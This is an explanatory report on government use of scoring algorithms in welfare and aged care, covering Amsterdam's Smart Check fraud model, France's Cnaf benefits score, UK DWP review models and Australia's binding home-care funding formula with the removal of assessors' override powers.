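The city could stop the model, but a wrongly flagged recipient could do little about the score. The auditors found that residents had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism non-profit. Dutch claimants can challenge a cut in their benefits, but only after the investigation is over. Albine Grumböck, a single mother, did so successfully in the 1980s after a neighbour who worked at the welfare office had secretly watched her home.

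### What Amsterdam set out to do

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it built its own model, Smart Check. It also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal led the cabinet to resign in 2021. Lighthouse Reports considers it unclear how large a part an algorithm played.

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen new welfare applications. Caseworkers normally screened these and passed suspicious ones to investigators. By the city's figures, more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people and to reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's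 *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an article from MIT Technology Review, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that shows how much each input contributes to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigation department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool in the Algorithm Register, one employee there checked whether the case was worth pursuing, a colleague investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision.

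The developers took the target variable, whether an application was "investigation-worthy", from 3,400 past investigations. The label is a judgement by city staff, not an accusation of fraud, and the city admitted that it was open to subjective interpretation. A model trained on this label learns what made earlier investigators suspicious as well as what was wrong with the applications.

### The Participation Council's objections

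The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalls that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" In response to the council's criticism, the developers reduced the number of inputs and dropped age.

After two more meetings, the council still wanted the city to abandon the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 1,600 applications would contain about 48 fraudulent ones, and the city would have to score the other 1,552 people to find them.

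Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because its members had strong feelings about the whole benefits system. Even if he was right, their objection about proportionality did not depend on those feelings, and no change to the model could answer it. The Participation Council could only advise, and the city went ahead after its data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte all approved the project. Members of the elected city council learned of Smart Check in March 2023, after developers had worked on it for years.

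### Which bias to measure

The developers ran their first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

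The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
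| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups.

That choice has a drawback, which follows from the table. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, against 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 13.7 per cent. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model would still have wrongly flagged

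13.7/53 = 26% of Dutch applicants

13.7/40 = 34% of non-Dutch applicants

An honest non-Dutch applicant would still have faced a higher risk than an honest Dutch one. The city's choice also made the gap in the last row harder to close. The false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. To reduce it for non-Dutch applicants, the city had to flag fewer of them, and it would normally drop the weakest cases first. The remaining flags would then be right more often, which widens the gap. Lighthouse Reports found that it did grow substantially.

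### How the city reweighted the data

To correct the bias against migrants, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. In a simple version, the records cover 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy. The developers count each investigation-worthy Western case as 1.25 cases and each other Western case as about 0.83. For the non-Western group, they count each investigation-worthy case as about 0.83 and each other case as 1.25. Each group then has the equivalent of 50 investigation-worthy cases in 100, so inputs that only reveal nationality don't improve the model's predictions.

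In testing, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the developers corrected only for nationality, and the gap between parents and people without children grew.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model can be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, and that correcting this may leave migrant women in certain areas worse off. Each smaller group also has fewer records, which makes bias against it harder to detect.

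### The live pilot

The city tested Smart Check on real applications for about three months in 2023. The city's register lists the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The model replaced the caseworkers' first screening and scored nearly 1,600 applications.

The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. The share of flagged applications that deserved investigation was almost the same as when caseworkers did the flagging. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

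The extra investigations are the easiest of these results to explain. More than half the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose the training share was exactly half, the true share among new applicants was 7 per cent, and the two populations were otherwise alike. For an applicant with a score of 0.56, the odds of being investigation-worthy would then be

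(0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) ≈ 0.096

That is a probability of about 9 per cent, so a score that indicated a probability above 50 per cent in the training data would have been wrong about ten times in eleven. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Correcting for a pattern in old cases can overshoot if new applicants differ from the old ones. Some of the change may also have been due to chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 women and 82 of 800 men, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes equally. The city could not tell which explanation was right, and de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate.

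Amsterdam's head of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the Smart Check pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry for Smart Check, last updated in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating, a claim the pilot's results did not support.

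### Did Amsterdam stop too soon?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that the city followed all the standard advice on responsible AI, including testing for bias, consulting the people affected and choosing a model it could explain. These steps helped the city discover the failure within months and stop before the model had scored tens of thousands of people, but they did not fix the subjective label or make the training cases resemble new applicants.

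De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, objects that stopping also meant choosing caseworkers whom the city's own test had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminated, and adds that the Participation Council had always said so.

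Berkers's objection would be strong if the model had found errors better than caseworkers did. In the pilot, however, it led to more investigations with about the same success rate, so it offered little benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination. The team could have had its extra year without affecting anyone by scoring applications in the background, as it had in the first test. The city is more open to criticism because it then promised a report on bias among its caseworkers and has postponed it several times.

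Applicants whom Smart Check wrongly flagged had better protection than Rotterdam's recipients, because several employees had to agree before Amsterdam refused them benefits. They could still wait longer for money they needed while an investigator went through their bank records. De Zwart asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a tool would also make mistakes, but a wrongly flagged person would receive an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of an investigation.

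### France's family benefits score

The French family benefits fund, Cnaf, uses scores from an algorithm to choose whom to check for overpayments and errors. *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), by the lawyers' union SAF, reports that the algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores a month. Low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit or the disability allowance all raise a score. Cnaf told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias.

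The pattern may have an innocent explanation. Benefits for people with low or irregular incomes depend on details that often change, so their claims probably contain more mistakes. The score could then predict errors well while directing most of the checks at the poorest families.

In October 2024, Amnesty International and 14 other organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system (Amnesty International, *France*, 2024). By January 2026 the coalition had 25 members. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsperson, had sent the court an opinion confirming serious discrimination. Solidaires, a trade union federation in the coalition, says that Cnaf recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects in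 an internal study from 2025.

Cnaf introduced and published a new version of its model in January 2026. Its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents this as a way to combine effective checks with transparency and ethics, under a new ethics committee. According to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), the fund was still defending the secrecy of its source code in court five days after publication. Publication lets outsiders test the new model, but it does not help people whom the old one selected.

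Notes from Cnaf (2025) show that its ethics working group had discussed replacing targeted checks with random ones, and expected that debate to be hard to avoid. Random checks would probably find less fraud per check, and Cnaf publicises the amount it finds, which it put at €508.8 million for 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. The Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) describes other French agencies' use of algorithms against fraud as uneven but strongly encouraged.

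Cnaf can withdraw the score, or the Conseil d'État can order it to. ENAR, the European Network Against Racism, reported that the coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026 and wanted the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across Europe. A family that loses benefits after a check can contest that decision, but overturning it would leave the score in place for everyone else.

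### The UK tests a model for choosing reviews

DWP had one machine-learning model in use and four more in development or testing in October 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The model in use flags suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which people ask for when they cannot wait for their first payment. DWP told the Public Accounts Committee that over three years staff had reviewed and rejected about 7,000 flagged requests, directly saving less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per rejected request. To judge whether the model is worth using, MPs would also need to know how many flagged applicants staff cleared and how long those applicants waited.

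A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, checks existing Universal Credit claims that the department considers at risk of being wrong. It had saved £581 million from 1.15 million reviews, or about £500 per review. In 2024–25, 80 per cent of the reviewed claims were correct, more than the department had expected. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme. They expect the programme to reach millions of people in the coming years.

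In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristics such as race or disability. The minister's answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

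Both statements can be true, because a review of a claim is not formally a fraud investigation. But a claimant whom a model selects for review still has to convince an official that her claim is correct, and the same questions about error rates and bias apply. If the department cuts her payment, she can ask it to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal. MPs can question ministers about the model, but the department decides whether to keep using it.

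## A fixed formula for home-care funding in Australia

Unlike staff in the UK's tests on benefit claims, who still make every decision, trained assessors in Australian home care have to accept the funding level that a formula produces. They interview an older person and enter the answers into a computer, and the formula, which is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, calculates the level. This requirement began on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and a programme called Support at Home took effect.

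Support at Home pays for services such as cleaning, help with washing, nursing and physiotherapy. Its stated purpose is to let older people keep living in their own homes. They need enough help to do so safely, and need it before their condition gets worse.

The formula does not learn from the cases it handles. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes it as rules-based. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing objects when journalists call it AI, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The objection is fair, but what past records measured still matters because the department used them to estimate part of the formula.

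### From the interview to a funding level

An assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. Assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone, according to *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's coverage of a Senate hearing. The assessor asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances and, where necessary, uses one or more of 11 clinically validated instruments, such as tests of mobility and memory. The assessor can also type notes into free-text boxes to help with writing a support plan, but the formula does not use these notes.

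Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation:

1. The formula identifies the person's functional abilities, meaning what they can and cannot do for themselves.
2. It considers how well the person's needs are already being met.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and similar help.

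Two 84-year-old women who both struggle to wash, dress and climb steps look the same in the first layer. If one lives with a daughter who helps her every morning and the other lives alone, the second layer separates them. If the woman who lives alone is also losing her memory, the third layer may raise her level further.

Directing money to people who lack help makes sense, but it means that a daughter's unpaid care can lower her mother's funding. The assessment then becomes wrong as soon as the daughter falls ill.

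The Aged Care Rules 2025, which are part of the law, set out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations, which the Rules leave out. In its simplest form, a regression equation adds up weighted factors:

extra need = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x records whether a person has a particular factor, and each β is that factor's weight, estimated from past data. A lawyer with only the Rules could therefore follow most of the reasoning but could not calculate a client's level.

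### Eight budgets and a queue

The result is one of eight levels of ongoing support, each with its own quarterly budget. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025) also lists three short-term classifications, including one for the last three months of life. At launch, annual budgets ranged from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide by the provider Trilogy Care.

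The gaps between levels are large. Level 4 was worth A$29,696 a year and level 5 A$39,697, so a person who just missed level 5 received A$10,001 less. If an hour of help cost A$100, the difference would pay for nearly two hours a week.

A separate algorithm assigns each person a priority category, which affects how soon the money arrives. A person can therefore be assigned a generous level of funding and still wait a long time to receive it.

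Older people already faced long waits before the formula became binding. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. *Support at Home leaving older people without care* (Egan, 2026) reports the Inspector-General of Aged Care's concern that people with higher needs often wait another 9 to 12 months after assessment for services to start.

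Some people get part of their budget in the meantime. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) provides for the government to divide the places at each level into interim and full ones. The Care Side, another provider, puts interim funding at 60 per cent of the approved amount. At level 5 that is about A$23,800, slightly more than the full level 3 budget of A$21,966.

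*End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a campaign petition, cites a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already been assessed as needing. Those deaths came before the formula became binding. The figure shows how much harm a wrong priority category could do, although it does not establish how many of those people would have lived longer with care.

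The department did not reassess people who already had packages under the old programme, because it considered that impractical. The petition's author describes their partner, who has a brain tumour and had been on level 3 of 4. A reassessment under the new system put the partner on level 3 of 8, with far less money, and the couple expected to give up physiotherapy. One case cannot show how common such cuts are, but it gives other people with old packages a reason not to ask for a reassessment when their needs grow.

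### What the formula was fitted to

The department began building prototypes in 2020. In 2022 it held a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. In a three-month national trial that began in April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments.

The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the national trial's data were good enough to build a classification system on. The firm's review, which is among the released papers, divides the data into the clinical instruments, other assessment questions and the services assessors recommended. Taylor Fry noted that the department was still working out how to translate recommended services into funding.

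This suggests that the target variable was the monetary value of the recommended services. If so, the formula estimates what a typical assessor would have recommended for a person with the same answers. Averaging over thousands of assessments would usefully remove the quirks of individual assessors, but not habits they share, such as recommending only the services they know are available. It also would not show whether the recommended services were enough to keep people safe at home.

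The data also had gaps. Assessors used the depression scale and each of the two incontinence scales with fewer than 3 per cent of participants (about 660 people). Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for using them. The shortage of memory tests is more worrying. Assessors rarely used them in the first half of the trial, and the department had to remind assessors that the tests were important. Equations based on those records could give too little weight to dementia, unless later data filled the gap.

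The department says it later changed the formula using more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao reports evidence to the Senate that the department never trialled the algorithm before the launch. Both statements can be true, because the 2023 trial collected answers to the tool's questions. Testing the algorithm would have meant comparing its funding levels with a careful clinical judgement of the same people.

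The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, 11 months after the launch. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman welcomed this but thought it was still unclear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool in the 2022 trial. In its review, the consulting firm Taylor Fry assumed that a person might keep the final say, and called this an important consideration in forming its opinion. It advised that a classification system meant to set funding should first run for a period without determining anyone's payments. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, which it said was outside its scope. The department therefore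 could not rely on the review as evidence for removing the override.

Officials told the Senate hearing that the government made that decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which it delivered in May 2024. The Medical Republic found that page 51 of the department's May 2025 guide for the assessment workforce still allowed assessors to override the tool.

The released papers show how the change reached assessors. On 14 October 2025 officials exchanged "dot points on override", which explained that classification decisions had to follow the criteria in the Rules. Five days later, in an email about one of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, an official wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but noted that the Rules omitted the third layer. The department therefore knew before the launch that outside experts would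 not find the third layer in the Rules.

On 31 October, the day before the launch, the department issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual, which limited overrides to short-term pathways, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. Assessors could no longer use an override to move someone from, for example, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support. In the manual, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2025) also told staff not to refer to an earlier guide, which it had decommissioned.

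The department planned to phone assessment organisations that day, using a script in which officials would thank assessors for their expertise and then explain the new limits. Providers and assessors told The Medical Republic's sister publication that they had heard of the change only a few days before the launch. The department says it met assessment organisations beforehand to clarify the rules.

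The override button stayed in the software, which prompted assessors to give a reason when they used it. The department planned to monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts with the assessors' employers. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach", but an organisation that depends on the contract has a clear incentive to discourage its staff from using the button.

The department gave a legal reason for the change. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act requires officials to decide classification levels using the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. Section 81-10 of the Rules sets the criteria for each level and, in the department's view, does not allow any level other than the tool's result. This explains why an assessor cannot depart from the formula, but not why the government wrote the Rules that way.

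Liao reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt. The comparison fits the way officials treated warnings from experienced staff as a problem of guidance, but it doesn't fit the legal position. A court could declare a Robodebt debt invalid because the calculation had no proper basis in law, whereas the law requires the home-care formula, which makes a wrong result much harder to challenge.

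### Why the department wanted a formula

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the senators that "the old system wasn't working". People with similar clinical needs received very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages at the highest of the four old levels, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also cited the A$4 billion that people had not spent under the old programme as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

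A gap as wide as 25 to 60 per cent is hard to explain by need alone, although some regions may have older or sicker populations. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people could also have left it unspent if they could not find a care worker or were saving it for a crisis.

Critics usually give too little attention to the argument from limited funds. If assessors generously moved 100 people from level 4 to level 5, it would cost about A$1 million a year, enough to fund 33 other people at level 4. A rule that treats similar people alike protects those 33 people, who are still in the queue and have no assessor to argue for them.

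A formula can be consistent and still wrong. It gives everyone with the same answers the same level of funding, even when the answers leave out something important. Assessors can also still record different answers for the same person, so some of the old inconsistency may have moved from the recommendation to the data entry.

The department could also have dealt with inconsistent overrides by requiring a second assessor's agreement, or by publishing each organisation's override rate and investigating the unusual ones, rather than banning overrides. In *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, Eagar, a professor at two Australian universities, argues that the government replaced clinical judgement on the basis of anecdotes. Eagar accepts that policy should rest on evidence but says nobody has made the case for trusting the algorithm over expert assessors. The department's regional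 figures are stronger evidence than anecdotes, but they show only that assessors disagreed, not that the formula is right more often than assessors are.

Some critics think the main purpose was to control spending. The National Aged Care Alliance, a coalition of 43 aged care bodies, wrote before the launch that much of the new design served to limit government spending rather than to meet individual needs. A binding formula makes the budget easier to forecast, since officials can change the total by adjusting the formula or the number of places. It also means that the organisation that chose the formula saves money when the formula underestimates someone's needs, though this does not prove that officials set the levels too low.

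### Fast-moving illness

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerves that control movement, and patients can lose the ability to walk, speak or swallow within months. An assessment of functional ability records what they can do on one day. A man who walks with a stick at his assessment may need a hoist before his funding arrives, so even an accurate assessment may no longer reflect his needs by then.

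MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argued in April that the system was "not just flawed" but harmful for people with motor neurone disease. On 3 June, after the tool had repeatedly failed to recognise urgent cases, the government announced a priority pathway for them. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, called the announcement a confession rather than a reform.

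The new pathway should help people with motor neurone disease, but it relies on officials to identify each disease that the formula handles badly. People with less common conditions, or with several that worsen together, may not have a national charity to argue for them. If assessors could override the formula, they could respond to any rapid decline without waiting for a new rule.

Age and frailty can have the same effect. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had classed as acceptable. The account does not show whether earlier care would have saved him.

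### Errors near a boundary

A second technical objection concerns the 11 instruments. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* sets out the critics' argument that the error rates of validated measures compound when a tool combines them. If each instrument gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be

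0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

This usually overstates the problem. Assessors use only the instruments that a person's answers call for, and one wrong answer often leaves the funding level unchanged. Independent errors also partly cancel out when a formula adds scores.

The more serious risk is to people near a boundary between levels. Suppose that level 5 starts at 50 points, and that a person's measured scores follow a bell curve around their true score, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Someone whose true score is 60 would score below 50 less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone whose true score is 52 would score below 50 about 31 per cent of the time, and would then receive A$10,001 a year less.

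Errors of this kind also place some people too high, but those people have no reason to complain. An assessor who could override the result might notice errors in both directions. In Allegheny County, screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and in home care, a score that is too low hurts the person assessed.

Another source of error is that the formula ignores what assessors write in the free-text boxes. An assessor may write that a woman manages the stairs only because she goes up once a day and stays there, but the formula uses only the recorded answer about stairs. Senator David Pocock, an independent, asked how important the notes could be if they did not affect the level of care or the priority. Officials replied that the assessment was about more than those two results, since the notes shape the support plan. But the plan has to fit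 within the budget that the formula allows.

Officials also ruled out exceptions for First Nations people. They told assessors to consider culturally appropriate assessment tools instead, such as a memory test developed for Indigenous Australians in the Kimberley region. A suitable tool should improve the answers that go into the formula, but it cannot help with needs that the formula does not count.

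### What happened to the review requests

An older person who disagrees with a classification can ask the department to review it. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, against 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. That is roughly ten times as many per month. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
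| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not reported | 65 |
| **Total finalised** | **606** |
| Still open | 383 |

The four reported outcomes add up to only 541, so 65 finalised requests have no published result. The department changed its decision in 22 per cent of all finalised requests, but in 59 per cent of the 224 known to have ended in a decision to affirm or change the level or priority. The 59 per cent figure is a better guide to a person's chances once a reviewer considers the merits, though the 65 missing results could alter it.

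At the earlier Senate hearing, officials had reported about 800 requests. They had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13 per cent. The share changed rose to 25 per cent for the next 425. The department may have dealt with the simplest cases first, or reviewers may have become more willing to change decisions.

More people withdrew their requests than won. Some of those who withdrew may have obtained a new assessment or a correction, and others may have given up, gone into residential care or died. The 102 people without standing may include relatives who wrote on an older person's behalf but weren't registered supporters, whom the law allows to act for that person. Without the reasons, nobody can tell how many of these 317 people had a good case.

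The formula's error rate can't be determined from the review requests. The old system handled more than 200,000 assessments in a year. If the new one handles a similar number, fewer than 1 per cent of the people assessed asked for a review. As with refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers, the error rate depends almost entirely on the cases that nobody challenged.

### Override, escalation and appeal compared

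The government says that review and escalation protect people whom the formula misjudges. These powers differ in who can use them and what they can change. The department also has a process for correcting mistakes in the assessment.

| Power | Who starts it | Timing | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The assessor | During the assessment, before the decision | Formerly the funding level; now only a move to a short-term pathway or residential care |
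| Correction | The assessment delegate, who makes the formal decision | Within 42 days of the decision | An identified error |
| Escalation | The assessor, in a complex case | No time limit announced | The answers entered, after which the formula sets the level again |
| Appeal (internal review) | The older person or a registered supporter | Request within 28 days of receiving the notice; 383 of 989 were still open in early June | The reviewer can affirm, vary or set aside the decision |

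An override is the quickest of these, because the assessor has just met or spoken to the older person and can act at once. An appeal requires a frail person, or a relative with the right legal status, to understand the decision, write to the department within four weeks and then wait.

Correction and escalation help when an answer is wrong, but they do little for someone whose needs the formula underestimates even when every answer is accurate. Liao explains that under the new escalation pathway assessors can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding. This could tempt a conscientious assessor to adjust the answers until the algorithm produces the right funding level. That might help one person, but it would make the records less accurate, and the department says it uses those records to improve the formula.

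The department argues that the Rules do not allow any ongoing level except the one the criteria produce. If that binds the assessor, it presumably also binds the reviewer on appeal. Most of the 132 successful requests would then have involved wrong answers, a wrong priority or some other mistake in the process.

The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps older people deal with the aged care system, called the escalation pathway "a sensible approach". Its chief executive, Craig Gear, wants independent advocates to take part and says the route to an appeal should be clearer. He also wants the process to allow for changes in a person's circumstances after the assessment. The government has said separately that a review route for exceptional circumstances should begin in January 2027. The value of that review will depend on whether the reviewer can set a different funding level or only run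 the formula again.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. MND Australia also welcomed the investigation, but warned that the inquiry would miss the central issue if it examined complaints but not the algorithm.

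The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not adequately explained to the public how answers lead to results. Without more transparency, he wrote, the tool was a "technological black box". He was describing what the public could see, whereas the official who had written a year earlier that it was not a black box meant that experts could examine this type of model if they had the equations.

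He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission: to make automated decisions open to review and to have an independent body audit them. The department cited its 2023 trial and the later assessments in its defence. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

His main recommendation was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, without committing to act on it, and referred to its escalation process.

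The investigation did not test whether the formula's clinical results were correct, or how often people received a wrong one, so its findings only partly support MND Australia's warning. They are strong evidence that people lack a good way to correct mistakes, but they do not show that the formula makes more mistakes than assessors did. The recommendation does not depend on that comparison, because even a formula that is usually right will sometimes produce a result that a clinician can see is wrong.

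### The Senate and the override bill

Ruston's Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 would go further than the Ombudsman's recommendation. It would let qualified assessors change the result when their clinical judgement showed that it was wrong. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool had contributed, and would allow a new assessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm's result was wrong.

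The right to a new assessment would come closest to a rollback, since it would cover people who missed the 28-day deadline. It would also lengthen a queue that is already long. If one in ten of 200,000 people asked for a new assessment, the queue would grow by 20,000.

Liao described the bill as being before the Senate. According to the campaign petition, the Senate has since passed it and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The bill had evidently not become law by late November, when a Senate committee was still asking for the same power.

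Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that the committee's interim report recommended that clinicians be allowed to override the algorithm and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee called for immediate legislation and blamed flawed automated scoring for severe delays in care.

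The tool is probably only one cause of the delays. The number of funded places limits how many people can start, and the long queues predate the binding formula. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, co-payments, rising prices and reliance on hardship applications, and says together they often accelerate people's decline. An override would let an assessor correct a person's level or priority but would not add places.

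Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties have signed an open letter asking for human oversight. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, has maintained that the tool works as intended. When he was asked on the radio whether a person could override it, he did not answer directly and said that "an algorithm is just a process".

The government has also announced an independent review of both the classification and priority mechanisms, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could answer the question the Ombudsman left open. They would need to have experienced clinicians reassess a random sample of people the tool has assessed, including those who never complained, without seeing the formula's result. Two clinicians should assess each person, because the department's strongest argument is that assessors disagree with each other.

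## What the law says about correcting and stopping automated decisions

Australian law requires home-care assessors to follow a formula's result. Elsewhere, most laws on automated decisions give a person who is refused some combination of notice, reasons and review by a human. Fewer require anyone to check, before a system is used, that it measures the right thing.

An invented case shows the difference. Ruth is 61, has severe arthritis and needs about 14 hours of help a week. She applies to a public agency for a home-help allowance. The agency's model uses earlier recipients' records to predict how many hours of paid help each applicant will use, and the agency pays the allowance if the prediction is at least 10. Hardly any companies offer home help in Ruth's town, so people there have used very little of it, and the model predicts 6 hours for her. An official spends a few minutes looking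 at the score and her file, which contains no factual errors, and signs a refusal.

### Which rules apply, and since when

| Rules | Whom they bind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), article 22 | Public bodies and companies | In application since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Developers and deploying organisations | Apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that decide on welfare, credit or jobs |
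| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Public bodies and companies | Provisions on automated decisions in force since 5 February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Issued in April 2025, with a year to put its minimum practices in place |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments | In effect since April 2019, updated in June 2025 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Organisations that build or use such systems | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

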